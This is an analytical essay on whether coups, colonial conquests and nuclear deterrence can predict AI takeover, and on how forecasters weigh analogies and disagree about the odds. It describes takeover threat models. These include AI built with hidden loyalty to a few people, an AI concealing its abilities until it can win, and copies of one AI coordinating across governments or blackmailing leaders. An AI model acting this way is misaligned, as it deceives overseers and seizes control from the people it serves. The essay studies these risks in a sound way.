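Someone who takes over a state from inside does not have to defeat its army, so coups are a closer precedent than wars for several of the takeover stories. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded.

That rate is much higher than most people would guess for a small group attacking a government. But Powell and Thyne count only open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite. Their failures exclude plots that the police uncovered or that the plotters abandoned because too few officers would join. They also count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, which is far from lasting control.

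Chin's precedent for sudden AI takeover is Chile's coup of 11 September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule in a day. Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36 percent in 1970 to 44 percent six months before the coup, but it could not stop the military from changing sides. Chin suggests that a capable AI might organise something similar remotely, and that people would have even less time to prepare if it had gained its abilities quickly.

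The September coup was less of a surprise than this account implies, because a tank regiment had already attacked the presidential palace on 29 June 1973. General Carlos Prats, the army's commander, put that revolt down within hours. He resigned in August after losing the support of other generals, and Augusto Pinochet replaced him. The high command had opposed the June revolt but led the September coup, which succeeded. Both were attempts against the same government, so the comparison is good evidence that the plotters' support inside the army decided the result.

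Pinochet depended on collaborators to keep power as well as to take it. His rule lasted almost 17 years. It ended after he lost a referendum in 1988 and other members of the military government refused to help him stay on.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this dependence. Soldiers and officials can refuse to cooperate, but if AI systems did their work, a few people might not need their cooperation. According to the paper, leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officers might openly build AI that obeys only them, hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that appear to serve everyone, or keep the most capable systems for their own use.

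Suppose a coup works only if every essential participant joins and keeps the secret, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them cooperate is about 12 percent with 20 participants and 73 percent with three. This assumes that they decide independently, whereas real conspirators influence one another. The calculation still shows how replacing participants with AI could make a coup much more likely to succeed, even if AI gave the plotters no better weapons.

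Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, and that protection would disappear if machines replaced them. The leaders of the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the secret police, but commanders of elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines trained to obey the plotters might have stormed the building.

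If AI let plotters stage a coup with fewer collaborators, the success rate in statistics like Powell and Thyne's would not necessarily rise. People tend to attempt a coup when they think they have enough support. If AI reduces the support they need, more people may try, including some with poor chances, and the number of successful coups could rise while the success rate stayed near 50 percent. Governments could also use AI to detect plots, and could refuse to put robots under one person's command. The historical rate is therefore a reasonable starting point for coups that still rely on people, but it gives little guidance about coups that do not.

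AI might also make the result of a coup last longer. Aschenbrenner warns in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would face "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". A ruler in that position could have ignored the 1988 referendum, but would still have had to trust the AI.

### Small leads and stolen models

All these routes require the leader to stay far enough ahead for long enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether it would. They imagine a scenario with numbered capability levels, in which a one-level lead might not be decisive but a 15-level lead might be.

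Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons to think a large lead would be hard to gain. Advancing AI may become steadily more expensive, while followers can learn from what the leader has already done, partly by training their own models on the answers of the leader's model. Followers can also steal the model itself. The two cite a scale of five security levels, whose top level means a company can stop the most determined operations by the most capable states. They wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, and that reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months.

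If a rival steals a leading company's model, the company's software lead shrinks to the age of the stolen copy. A company that was a year ahead would be only two months ahead if the stolen model was two months old. The rival may still have fewer chips, though. With a fifth as many, it could run only about a fifth as many AI researchers, so the leader could begin to pull away again. If progress was very fast, the rival might have to steal more than once to keep up.

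Aschenbrenner agrees with much of this. He thinks Chinese spies could easily steal American AI companies' most important secrets, given the security he saw in 2024. A thief who took fewer precautions might even get through an intelligence explosion first. The risk of theft therefore makes him less confident that the United States would win, but he still believes somebody could win decisively.

He argues that a lead of months could be enough, and suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to disable older militaries before the systems' owners had deployed them widely. This would avoid the delay of building tanks and aircraft, but the argument depends entirely on the feedback loop in AI research opening a large gap within months and on digital attacks being enough to disable those militaries.

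According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, other believers in a decisive lead think the leader could use even a brief advantage to shut down every competing AI project, by threats or by force, and so make its position permanent. This is probably their best answer to the argument that rivals would catch up. The United States could not do the same to the Soviet nuclear programme between 1945 and 1949, when it had too few bombs to be sure of stopping it. Aschenbrenner himself prefers a bargain in which the leader promises not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of AI, and they all agree to limits on the spread of AI.

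Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply differently to the feedback loop argument. They argue that even if an intelligence explosion happened, the country that started it might lose control of its AI, and then no human government would have the advantage. This is a strong objection to a country's hope of winning a race, but it is no reason to worry less about takeover, because the AI could still take control.

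Rivals might also attack before the leader was ready. The Soviet Union could hardly have destroyed the Manhattan Project, but China and the United States could each try to sabotage or bomb the other's data centres. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the threat of such attacks could deter everyone from building superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, argues in reply that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence about the other's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war.

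Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that rivals would interrupt the leader, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to react. But they think a government might risk nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Whether rivals would intervene may therefore depend on how visible the leader's progress is.

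### Nuclear deterrence

The United States faced no nuclear retaliation when it alone had nuclear weapons, but a country that tried to dominate the world with AI would. In a chapter of RAND's 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon illustrates this obstacle with North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have conquered such a country unless another great power protected it. Now North Korea can deter an invasion because it might destroy a few of the invader's cities.

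Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, in which strength and skill mattered most. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A much weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. Even enormous economic growth from AI would not change this, unless the leading country could destroy its opponent's weapons before they were used or intercept nearly all of them.

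Fearon thinks a successful first strike and effective missile defence are both unlikely. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missiles and hidden stores at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. A country that felt threatened could hide and move its weapons more often, add decoys and isolate its command systems from outside networks. If missile defence improved, the country could look for delivery methods that the defence did not cover.

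Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 percent. If the attacker also had a defence with a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving weapon, the chance that none got through would rise to about 82 percent. Two imperfect measures together could do much more than either alone, which helps Aschenbrenner's case. But the attacker would have to know that these figures were correct. If both measures relied on the same faulty software, they might fail together.

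Patell and Guest (2026) similarly argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that to gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, an attacker must reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it can accept. Many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. They cite Coates, who examined those conditions and found such an advantage unlikely even if only one country had powerful AI.

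Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to meet the conditions anyway. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines and that automated factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would let a country destroy a rival's forces with few casualties of its own.

Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree partly about which side could adapt faster. Fearon accepts that AI might temporarily make an existing nuclear force more vulnerable, but he expects its owner to respond and notes that the attacker also needs time to manufacture new systems and train its forces to use them. Hiding existing weapons better is usually quicker than building a nearly perfect system to find them. This favours the defender if the lead develops over years, but not necessarily if it develops over weeks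 and the defender learns of it too late.

They also disagree on how to reason about an intelligence nobody has seen. Fearon compares some arguments about superintelligence to Calvinball, a game from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. If a forecaster may assume any ability that physics permits, no defence can be good enough. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a general's private coin toss.

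Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They cite a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence that deterrence will hold, but it doesn't justify confidence that deterrence will fail, because gorillas would be equally bad at guessing what humans cannot do.

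Fearon admits a large exception for an AI that could control or blackmail a country's leaders, and he is not sure what anyone could do about it. The nuclear weapons that protect a state from invasion do not protect its government from its own officials. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 despite having tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

A coup is therefore a more plausible way than conquest for an AI or a small group to gain control of a nuclear power. But the other nuclear powers would still have their weapons. To control the world, the coup's leaders would need to disarm those countries, persuade them to submit or take over their governments too. A human conspiracy would find it very difficult to take over several rival governments at once. Copies of one AI system working for several governments might find it easier, provided that they shared a goal and those governments had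 come to depend on them.

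## Objections to predicting decisive events from history

Several objections suggest that a forecaster could describe every conquest, war and coup correctly and still be wrong to use them to predict a takeover. These objections also apply to using history to predict that nothing dramatic will happen.

### Selection

People write books about Cortés because he won. Suppose 100 small bands had each set out to conquer an empire with a 3 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95 percent, and three successes would be a typical result. A reader who had heard only of the winners might conclude that small bands usually win.

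Kokotajlo anticipates this objection in his essay for AI Impacts. He accepts that some famous conquerors may just have been lucky, but he thinks it can't be a coincidence that three of them came from one small region in one period, with dozens of less spectacular conquerors after them. The clustering does suggest a common cause, but it is weak evidence about the odds of success, because Spain and Portugal were sending out nearly all the long-range European expeditions at the time. Nearly all the successes would therefore have come from there whether one attempt in three succeeded or one in thirty.

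His better argument is that the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest in the Americas, both fell. A list of the largest empires doesn't depend on how the invasions turned out, so it avoids the bias. Two cases are very little data, though. A forecaster who began with no opinion about the success rate could conclude only that it probably lies between 37 and 98 percent. A worldwide list would also include the great Asian states of the sixteenth century, none of which small European forces conquered. They hardly tried, presumably because they expected to lose, so the invasions that did take place were the more promising ones.

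Kokotajlo also writes that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to fail to conquer. But Europeans did fail elsewhere in Asia. In 1596 a small band of Spanish and Portuguese adventurers killed the ruler of Cambodia, then helped put a prince of their choice on the throne. In 1599 their opponents killed most of them in Phnom Penh.

The success rate also depends on whether one counts targets or attempts. Pizarro turned back on two voyages towards Peru before succeeding on the third, so Peru counts as one success in one target, but arguably one in three attempts. Forecasting whether a particular AI would succeed requires the rate per attempt, while forecasting whether humanity would eventually lose to any of the systems that might try requires the higher rate per target.

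### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent on average. Those who had just read that the British won put it at about 57 percent.

Everyone who studies Cortés today knows that he won in 1521, so his flight from Tenochtitlan the year before looks like a setback on the way to victory. If he had drowned while fleeing, the same facts would look like proof that a few hundred men can't conquer an empire.

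Hindsight also distorts judgements about who reasoned well. Jervis (1968) points out in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that a view that later proves wrong may have had as much evidence for it at the time as the correct one, or more. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but he fitted each new event to his existing beliefs much as Neville Chamberlain did. So a person who foresaw one upheaval did not necessarily have a better method than the people who missed it.

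The best protection against hindsight is to use judgements that people recorded before they knew the outcome, such as the CIA's estimate that the first Soviet bomb test would probably come in 1953. Kokotajlo tried something similar by writing down, before he read a long history of the conquests, what he expected to conclude and how confident he was. He was 80 percent confident he would conclude that Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without disease, and he later marked this correct. He was 65 percent confident he would find that the Aztecs lacked diplomatic cunning, and he marked this unclear. The second result matters more because superior cunning was a large part of his explanation for the conquests.

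Writing the predictions down made it harder for him to forget the disappointing ones. But he already knew who had won, and he was predicting his own opinions and grading the predictions himself.

### Outdated history

Kokotajlo's reading included William Prescott's 1840s history of the conquests. Dominik Lukeš, who writes about metaphor and analogy, thinks relying on such old histories is a common problem. In *So you think you have a historical analogy?* (2019), he recommends newer books to anyone who bases historical analogies on what they learned at school, singling out rationalists, economists and futurists. He argues that the popular picture of the past dates from the nineteenth century and exaggerates how long Europe has been dominant. In the account he prefers, European dominance began with the Industrial Revolution and was complete only at the end of the nineteenth century. Until then,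 the Spaniards in America mostly held enclaves that gradually expanded, and they negotiated with the people around them.

If Lukeš is right, the conquests were not sudden, so they are a poor precedent for a sudden takeover. He told Kokotajlo in an online discussion that calling Cortés a conqueror means believing Cortés's own propaganda. Kokotajlo answered that what mattered was how long the local people still had a realistic chance of driving the invaders out. If they lost that chance within a few years, the conquest was quick, even if Spanish rule took a century to reach most villages.

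This reply applies Kokotajlo's idea of a point of no return to the sixteenth century. It is good in principle, but it is hard to establish when that point came. Manco Inca besieged Cusco in 1536 and might have retaken it, so the Incas probably still had a realistic chance three years after Pizarro entered the city.

Newer books do not settle the causes either. John Thornton, one of the historians Lukeš recommends, argues that the Spaniards had too few horsemen for cavalry to be decisive and that indigenous armies soon learned to counter them. Devereaux considers horses much more important. Lukeš expects later historians to revise the books on his list. A forecaster can still look for lessons that hold under every serious explanation. Nearly all the explanations fit the lesson that newcomers can win by recruiting local allies, but only some fit the lesson that a modest lead in technology is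 enough.

### Reference class tennis

People can agree about every past event and still disagree about which ones AI resembles, even if one comparison will seem obvious afterwards. Yudkowsky called this problem "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). One LessWrong contributor had classed the intelligence explosion with prophecies of a new world, and said these had always failed. Robin Hanson classed it with the beginnings of farming and industry, and so expected much faster growth across the whole economy. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, after which anyone who had expected business as usual would have looked foolish.

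Yudkowsky accepts that past cases sometimes predict better than detailed reasoning does. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. But each student was writing an essay much like their earlier ones. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Farming, industry and AI differ from one another far more than two essays do.

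Forecasters' starting estimates for AI takeover depend on which historical events they choose for comparison. They could start from nearly 50 percent, the success rate of the open coup attempts that Powell and Thyne counted, or from zero, because nobody has ever gained control of the whole world.

Hanson replied that he had never meant to end the argument by choosing a reference class, and that he had answered Yudkowsky's other arguments at length. He thinks everyone who predicts the future relies on abstractions, and that forecasters should ask how reliable each has been. Growth rates are a familiar abstraction with a known record. He asked Yudkowsky to examine how well past predictions using "intelligence" and "self-improvement" had done.

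Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and settle for vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly in one place. He is right that a few loosely similar cases can't end the discussion. But Hanson's demand is also fair, because vague predictions can be wrong too, and neither of them had a systematic record of how often such predictions are wrong.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

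The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because anyone who knew the content of a discovery in advance would already have made it.

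The argument is especially relevant to AI takeover, which would depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Popper also explained why astronomers' success at prediction should not encourage historians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that most scientific predictions are conditional, meaning they state that one thing will happen if another does. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repeats its movements, but societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper added that trends, unlike laws, can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. This warning applies equally to forecasts that economic growth will continue as before and to forecasts that extend a graph of AI progress.

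Popper accepted conditional predictions about society, and much of the argument about takeover can take that form. Davidson's model, for example, implies that progress will accelerate if AI does all the research and the returns to that research are high enough. Popper's objection applies to the further claim that these conditions will hold.

People can also predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. When Yudkowsky and Christiano made their forecasts for the mathematical olympiad, neither could have described the system that later reached gold-medal standard, but both could give probabilities. An argument that discoveries are unpredictable does not refute a forecast of 10 percent, though it is a good reason to keep forecasts well away from 0 and 100 percent. Popper's argument also relies on the past, because its first step assumes that knowledge will go on shaping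 history as it has so far.

### Leaders who reasoned from analogy

Scholars of foreign policy have studied what people do with historical comparisons when they have to act on them. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, examines the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965, using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. He finds that three comparisons mattered most:

- **Munich, 1938.** Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war came anyway. The comparison implied that giving way would encourage more aggression.
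- **Korea, 1950.** The United States saved a southern ally from a communist north, but China entered the war when American troops advanced towards its border. The comparison favoured fighting in Vietnam while escalating gradually.
- **Dien Bien Phu, 1954.** Vietnamese communists defeated a French army and ended French rule. The comparison implied that the Americans might lose too.

The first two comparisons outweighed the third. Khong argues that the officials used these comparisons to reach their decision, as well as to justify it. The comparisons helped them judge what was at stake, which options were open and how risky each was. According to a reader's notes on *Analogies at War*, he attributes the mistakes to ordinary psychology. People choose a past case because it looks similar on the surface, then hold on to it and ignore evidence against it.

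In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended that officials write down the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one before drawing any lesson. George Ball, a senior State Department official, had done something similar in October 1964. He noted that in Korea the United States had acted with a United Nations mandate, in support of a stable government, against an army that had openly crossed a border. None of this was true of South Vietnam. His list was good, but his colleagues escalated the war anyway, so listing differences helps only when people let them change their minds.

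Jervis studied which events people learn from in a 1976 book, which Domsalla summarises in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*. An event influences people's later judgement more if they experienced it themselves, if it came early in their adult life, and if it had serious consequences for them or their country. Its influence also depends on whether they know of other events that might suggest a different view. A vivid event may not resemble the current situation, and after a success people rarely ask whether they were just lucky. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher whose career began with a famous breakthrough might expect too many more breakthroughs.

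E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* notes that political actors invoke the past to sell policies they already wanted. David and Prémont's *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003* quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who called the past "an enormous grab bag with a prize for everybody". A company has a reason to compare AI to the Manhattan Project if it wants government money, or to electricity if it wants to avoid regulation.

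These studies show how people misuse analogies under pressure, but they don't establish that careful forecasters would do better without analogies. Vietnam is also a selected case, since scholars have more reason to study the thinking behind a disaster than behind a success.

### How well experts predict

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political forecasting on a much larger scale. From the mid-1980s until 2003, he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as more political freedom in a country, less, or about the same, and the experts gave each answer a probability. Tetlock then checked whether events they had called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time, and whether they had given higher probabilities to events that happened than to events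 that did not.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that the political experts he studied forecast barely better than if they had given every outcome an equal chance. They did worse than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the recent trend. Events they called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined many smaller ones, and did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own field.

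Tetlock's results are a strong reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain that an AI takeover will or won't happen. They also support a crude use of history, because rules based only on the past predicted better than his experts did. But such rules can't predict something that has never happened. A yearly forecast that nobody will take over the world has always been right, and it would stay right until the year of a takeover, when the error would be disastrous. Tetlock could score his experts against thousands of outcomes, but a permanent takeover could happen only once.

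### Whether an analogy needs testing

Much writing about the past avoids this sort of scoring because the writers deny that they are predicting anything. The economics writer Noah Smith challenged them in *On the wisdom of the historians* (2022). One of his examples was an article by Devereaux that compared the January 2021 attack on the United States Capitol to the rise of tyrants in ancient Greece and warned that would-be tyrants keep trying until they succeed. Smith called this a theory and wanted it tested by checking whether people could have told in advance which ambitious leaders would persist and which would give up. Without a test, he argued, writers can pick whichever examples suit their politics.

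Devereaux replied in *New Acquisitions* that historians claim only that if certain conditions once led to a result, similar conditions may do so again. He declined to say how likely that is, because he thinks unforeseen circumstances overwhelm any calculation. He also objected that turning history into data discards too much. One well-known study of whether democracies fight each other counts the United States of 1812 as a democracy despite slavery, but not Britain, which had an elected parliament. A map of recorded battles makes the Mongolian steppe look peaceful because the people there left few written records.

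A reader answered that calling something possible is already a prediction. Donald Trump could conceivably declare himself king of Antarctica, but nobody warns about it, so people who warn about an event imply that the chance of it is worth considering.

The reader is right, and the point applies to Kokotajlo. Devereaux allows claims like his that small forces can "occasionally" conquer large regions. But Kokotajlo also claims that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people think. That is a claim about probability, so Smith can reasonably demand a test. The test would run into Devereaux's problem, because someone compiling a list of conquests by small forces would have to decide whether to include Cortés. About 99 percent of the attackers at Tenochtitlan were local allies, and the decision could change the result.

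Peter Turchin, who tests mathematical models against historical data, agrees that the records are distorted but thinks they are still useful if researchers also model how the records came to exist. For conquests, that would mean estimating how many expeditions disappeared without leaving an account.

### Calling AI unprecedented

A forecaster who accepted all these objections might give up on history and reason only about AI itself. *But AI is Different*, an essay from June 2026, argues that believers in takeover already do this whenever a comparison goes against them. It gives three examples. When sceptics say that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, believers answer that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When told that humans and chimpanzees don't pursue one goal relentlessly, they answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find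 ways to do so. They also say that a smarter system would get around the shortages of computing power that, according to sceptics, limit AI research.

In each case, the essay argues, believers avoid the comparison by imagining a system so powerful that the comparison no longer applies. Observations of present-day AI can't count as evidence against such a system, which would explain why well-informed people with the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1 to 50 percent. The essay adds that scholars still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output. If people can't explain past events even with full records, it argues, they should do even worse at predicting an unprecedented one from first principles.

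This criticism fits some arguments better than others. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI hides its abilities until it can win, is very hard to refute by watching current systems. The claim that AI research has a feedback loop is easier to test. The essay says that current systems show no self-improvement, but the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic five months later is evidence against this, and a slowdown would have been evidence for it.

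One reader of the essay thought the usefulness of history depends on the question. Earlier technologies are a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI will do all mental work, because electricity and television had no comparable way to do such work.

Luci, which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent with an obvious stake in the dispute, also replied to the essay. It argued that the essay's best point applies to both sides. If people can't agree on what caused well-documented events, they also can't be confident that AI belongs in the same class as coerced populations or past technology scares. Luci said that putting AI in a familiar class requires as much justification as taking it out of one, and concluded that wide uncertainty is the reasonable response.

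Wide uncertainty is incompatible with a very low estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a sudden takeover is 0.1 percent if AI resembles earlier technologies, and 20 percent if it differs from them in the ways believers describe. If the forecaster considers both cases equally likely, the overall chance is about 10 percent. If the forecaster is 90 percent sure of the resemblance, the overall chance is still about 2 percent. Getting below half a percent would require being about 98 percent sure, and the disputes over causes and reference classes make that much confidence very hard to justify.

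They don't justify a high estimate either. The 20 percent in this example is an assumption about AI, not a figure drawn from any historical case. If it were 2 percent, the evenly divided forecaster would arrive at about 1 percent. Luci also argued that uncertainty calls for caution when one kind of mistake would be far worse than the other. That is a reason to prepare for a takeover even if its probability is only a few percent, but it doesn't make a takeover more likely.

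## How forecasters weigh analogies, and what they now predict

People who reason from history often rely on one vivid case, as American officials did with Munich. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, designed a procedure that requires experts to consider several cases and does not let them make the final prediction. They also measured how often its predictions were right, which few advocates of historical analogies have done.

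### Structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list as many past cases similar to a current situation as they could. The experts rated how similar each case was and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the current situation. An administrator then derived a forecast from these answers, for instance by taking the outcome of the case the expert had rated most similar.

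The test used eight real conflicts, which Green and Armstrong disguised. In one, artists occupied a museum to demand money from their government. In another, professional athletes threatened to strike unless they received 55 percent of their sport's revenue. The others included a hostile bid for a telephone company and a quarrel over a dam that brought two countries' troops to their border. The experts had to say what the parties eventually decided.

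Experts who used only their judgement were right 32 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right about 28 percent of the time in a related study that Green and Armstrong published in 2011, according to Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*. Using structured analogies raised accuracy to 46 percent, and to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together made no difference.

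A gain of 14 percentage points is large for a procedure that takes so little effort, but the forecasts were still wrong more than half the time. The 60 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because experts with that much relevant experience might have done better with any method.

The unaided experts were no more accurate when they were confident. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 28 percent of 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 percent of 35 low-confidence forecasts. With so few forecasts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

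In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasts from role-playing, in which people acted out the parties in a conflict, were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for structured analogies and about a third for game theorists. It is unclear how well role-playing would work for forecasting an AI takeover, because a person playing the AI would have to guess how an AI behaves, which is much of what forecasters disagree about.

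Suppose a historian uses structured analogies to forecast whether an attempted AI takeover would succeed quickly. The historian rates Plassey 6 out of 10 for similarity, the Moscow coup of 1991 a 5, Cortés in Mexico a 4, and Narváez's expedition to Florida a 3. If the forecast follows the most similar case, it is success, because Clive won at Plassey. But if the historian had given the Moscow coup a 7, the forecast would be failure. Weighting every case by its similarity changes the forecast less, because success would get 10 of the 18 points, or 56 percent, with the original ratings and 50 percent with the higher rating for Moscow.

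The procedure would at least put Florida and Moscow on the list beside Mexico. It could not supply personal experience of a similar case, which the best forecasters in the experiment had. Many people have that experience of pay disputes, but nobody alive has seen a few hundred men take over an empire.

### Kokotajlo's recorded predictions

Before reading Prescott's history of the conquests, Kokotajlo assigned probabilities to eleven predictions about what he would find. By his own grading, seven were clearly right, one was probably right, two were unclear or probably wrong, and one was wrong. The wrong one was his exact ranking of the most useful Spanish technologies, which he had given only a 20 percent chance.

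His eleven probabilities add up to 7.75, so if they were accurate he should have expected about eight correct answers, which is almost exactly what he got. He also reported surprises that went against his view. The Aztecs had far better intelligence about Cortés than he had assumed. He had also left ships off his list of important technologies, but then learned that a small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for their victory.

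The grades are less reliable. Kokotajlo graded his prediction about Cortés's chances without disease as correct, partly because he believed that Cortés had ruled all of Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. Townsend doubts that Cortés had such control. Someone who had read newer histories than Prescott's might have graded the prediction differently. Nobody can check it directly, because the war happened only once, with smallpox.

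A reader pointed out at the time that several other questions were vague. Two people could easily disagree about whether the Aztecs had "some sort of diplomatic cunning disadvantage". Kokotajlo also admitted that he may have forgotten one of his predictions by the time he reached the relevant chapters, and so missed evidence about it.

A more serious gap is that Kokotajlo made predictions about disease, cunning and technology, but none about how much the Spaniards owed to their local allies. He and the historians differ most on that point, so he would have learned little about his biggest possible mistake even from perfect scores. In a stronger test, someone else would grade the answers, using several historians who disagree. The test could also cover less famous expeditions whose outcomes the forecaster doesn't know. If Kokotajlo's explanation is right, he should be able to tell whether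 an expedition succeeded from a description of its men, weapons and allies.

### How much three conquests are worth

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance to the claim that a small force with a moderate advantage could quickly take over today's world. The forecaster then learns about the conquest of Mexico and judges that such a conquest was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For example, it might have had a 60 percent chance if small forces can generally do this, and a 20 percent chance if they need unusual help, such as an epidemic.

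The calculation is easiest with odds. A 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false triples the odds, giving 3 to 19. That is a probability of 3/22, or about 14 percent.

A forecaster might be tempted to apply the same factor of three again for Peru and for the Portuguese ports. The three factors multiply to 27, so the odds would become 27 to 19 and the probability would rise from 5 percent to about 59 percent.

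That result is wrong because the three conquests are linked. Multiplying is valid only if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning about one conquest would not change how likely we think the others were. But Pizarro consulted Cortés before he sailed, used the same kinds of weapons, and probably also benefited from an Old World disease. Even if small forces usually need unusual help, someone who knew that the Spaniards had won in Mexico should have given them a good chance in Peru, so their success there adds only slightly to the evidence for the claim. Albuquerque's victories are somewhat more independent because he had no help from disease, but he came from a neighbouring country with similar ships and guns.

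The table shows how much the answer depends on this. The ratios are illustrative.

| How the forecaster counts the evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico alone | 3 | 14% |
| All three, if Mexico's success fully explains the other two | 3 | 14% |
| All three, partly linked (3 × 1.5 × 1.2) | 5.4 | 22% |
| The same, plus two failed expeditions (× 0.7 for each) | 2.6 | 12% |
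| All three, treated as independent | 27 | 59% |

The calculation should include failures because they are more likely if the claim is false. Two modest failures are enough to bring the estimate back below its value after counting Mexico alone.

The starting figure matters at least as much as the evidence. With the partly linked ratio of 5.4, a forecaster who began at 1 percent would end at about 5 percent, and one who began at 20 percent would end at about 57 percent. The same historical evidence can therefore raise both estimates and still leave them far apart. Forecasters usually get their starting figure by choosing a reference class, and these two probably already disagreed about which one to use.

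### Experts who argued and did not converge

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has spent several years measuring this kind of disagreement. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to human survival with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

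Both groups had underestimated AI's progress. They had given AI less than a 10 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters' estimate was lower. This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI improves. It is a much weaker reason to distrust their forecasts about extinction, because someone who underestimates AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that capable AI won't kill everyone.

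The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical worked together to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how far a complicated argument should outweigh the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which is close to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson over reference classes.

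Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts rather than to each expert's own uncertainty. The experts' forecasts also fell far short of those of AI company leaders.

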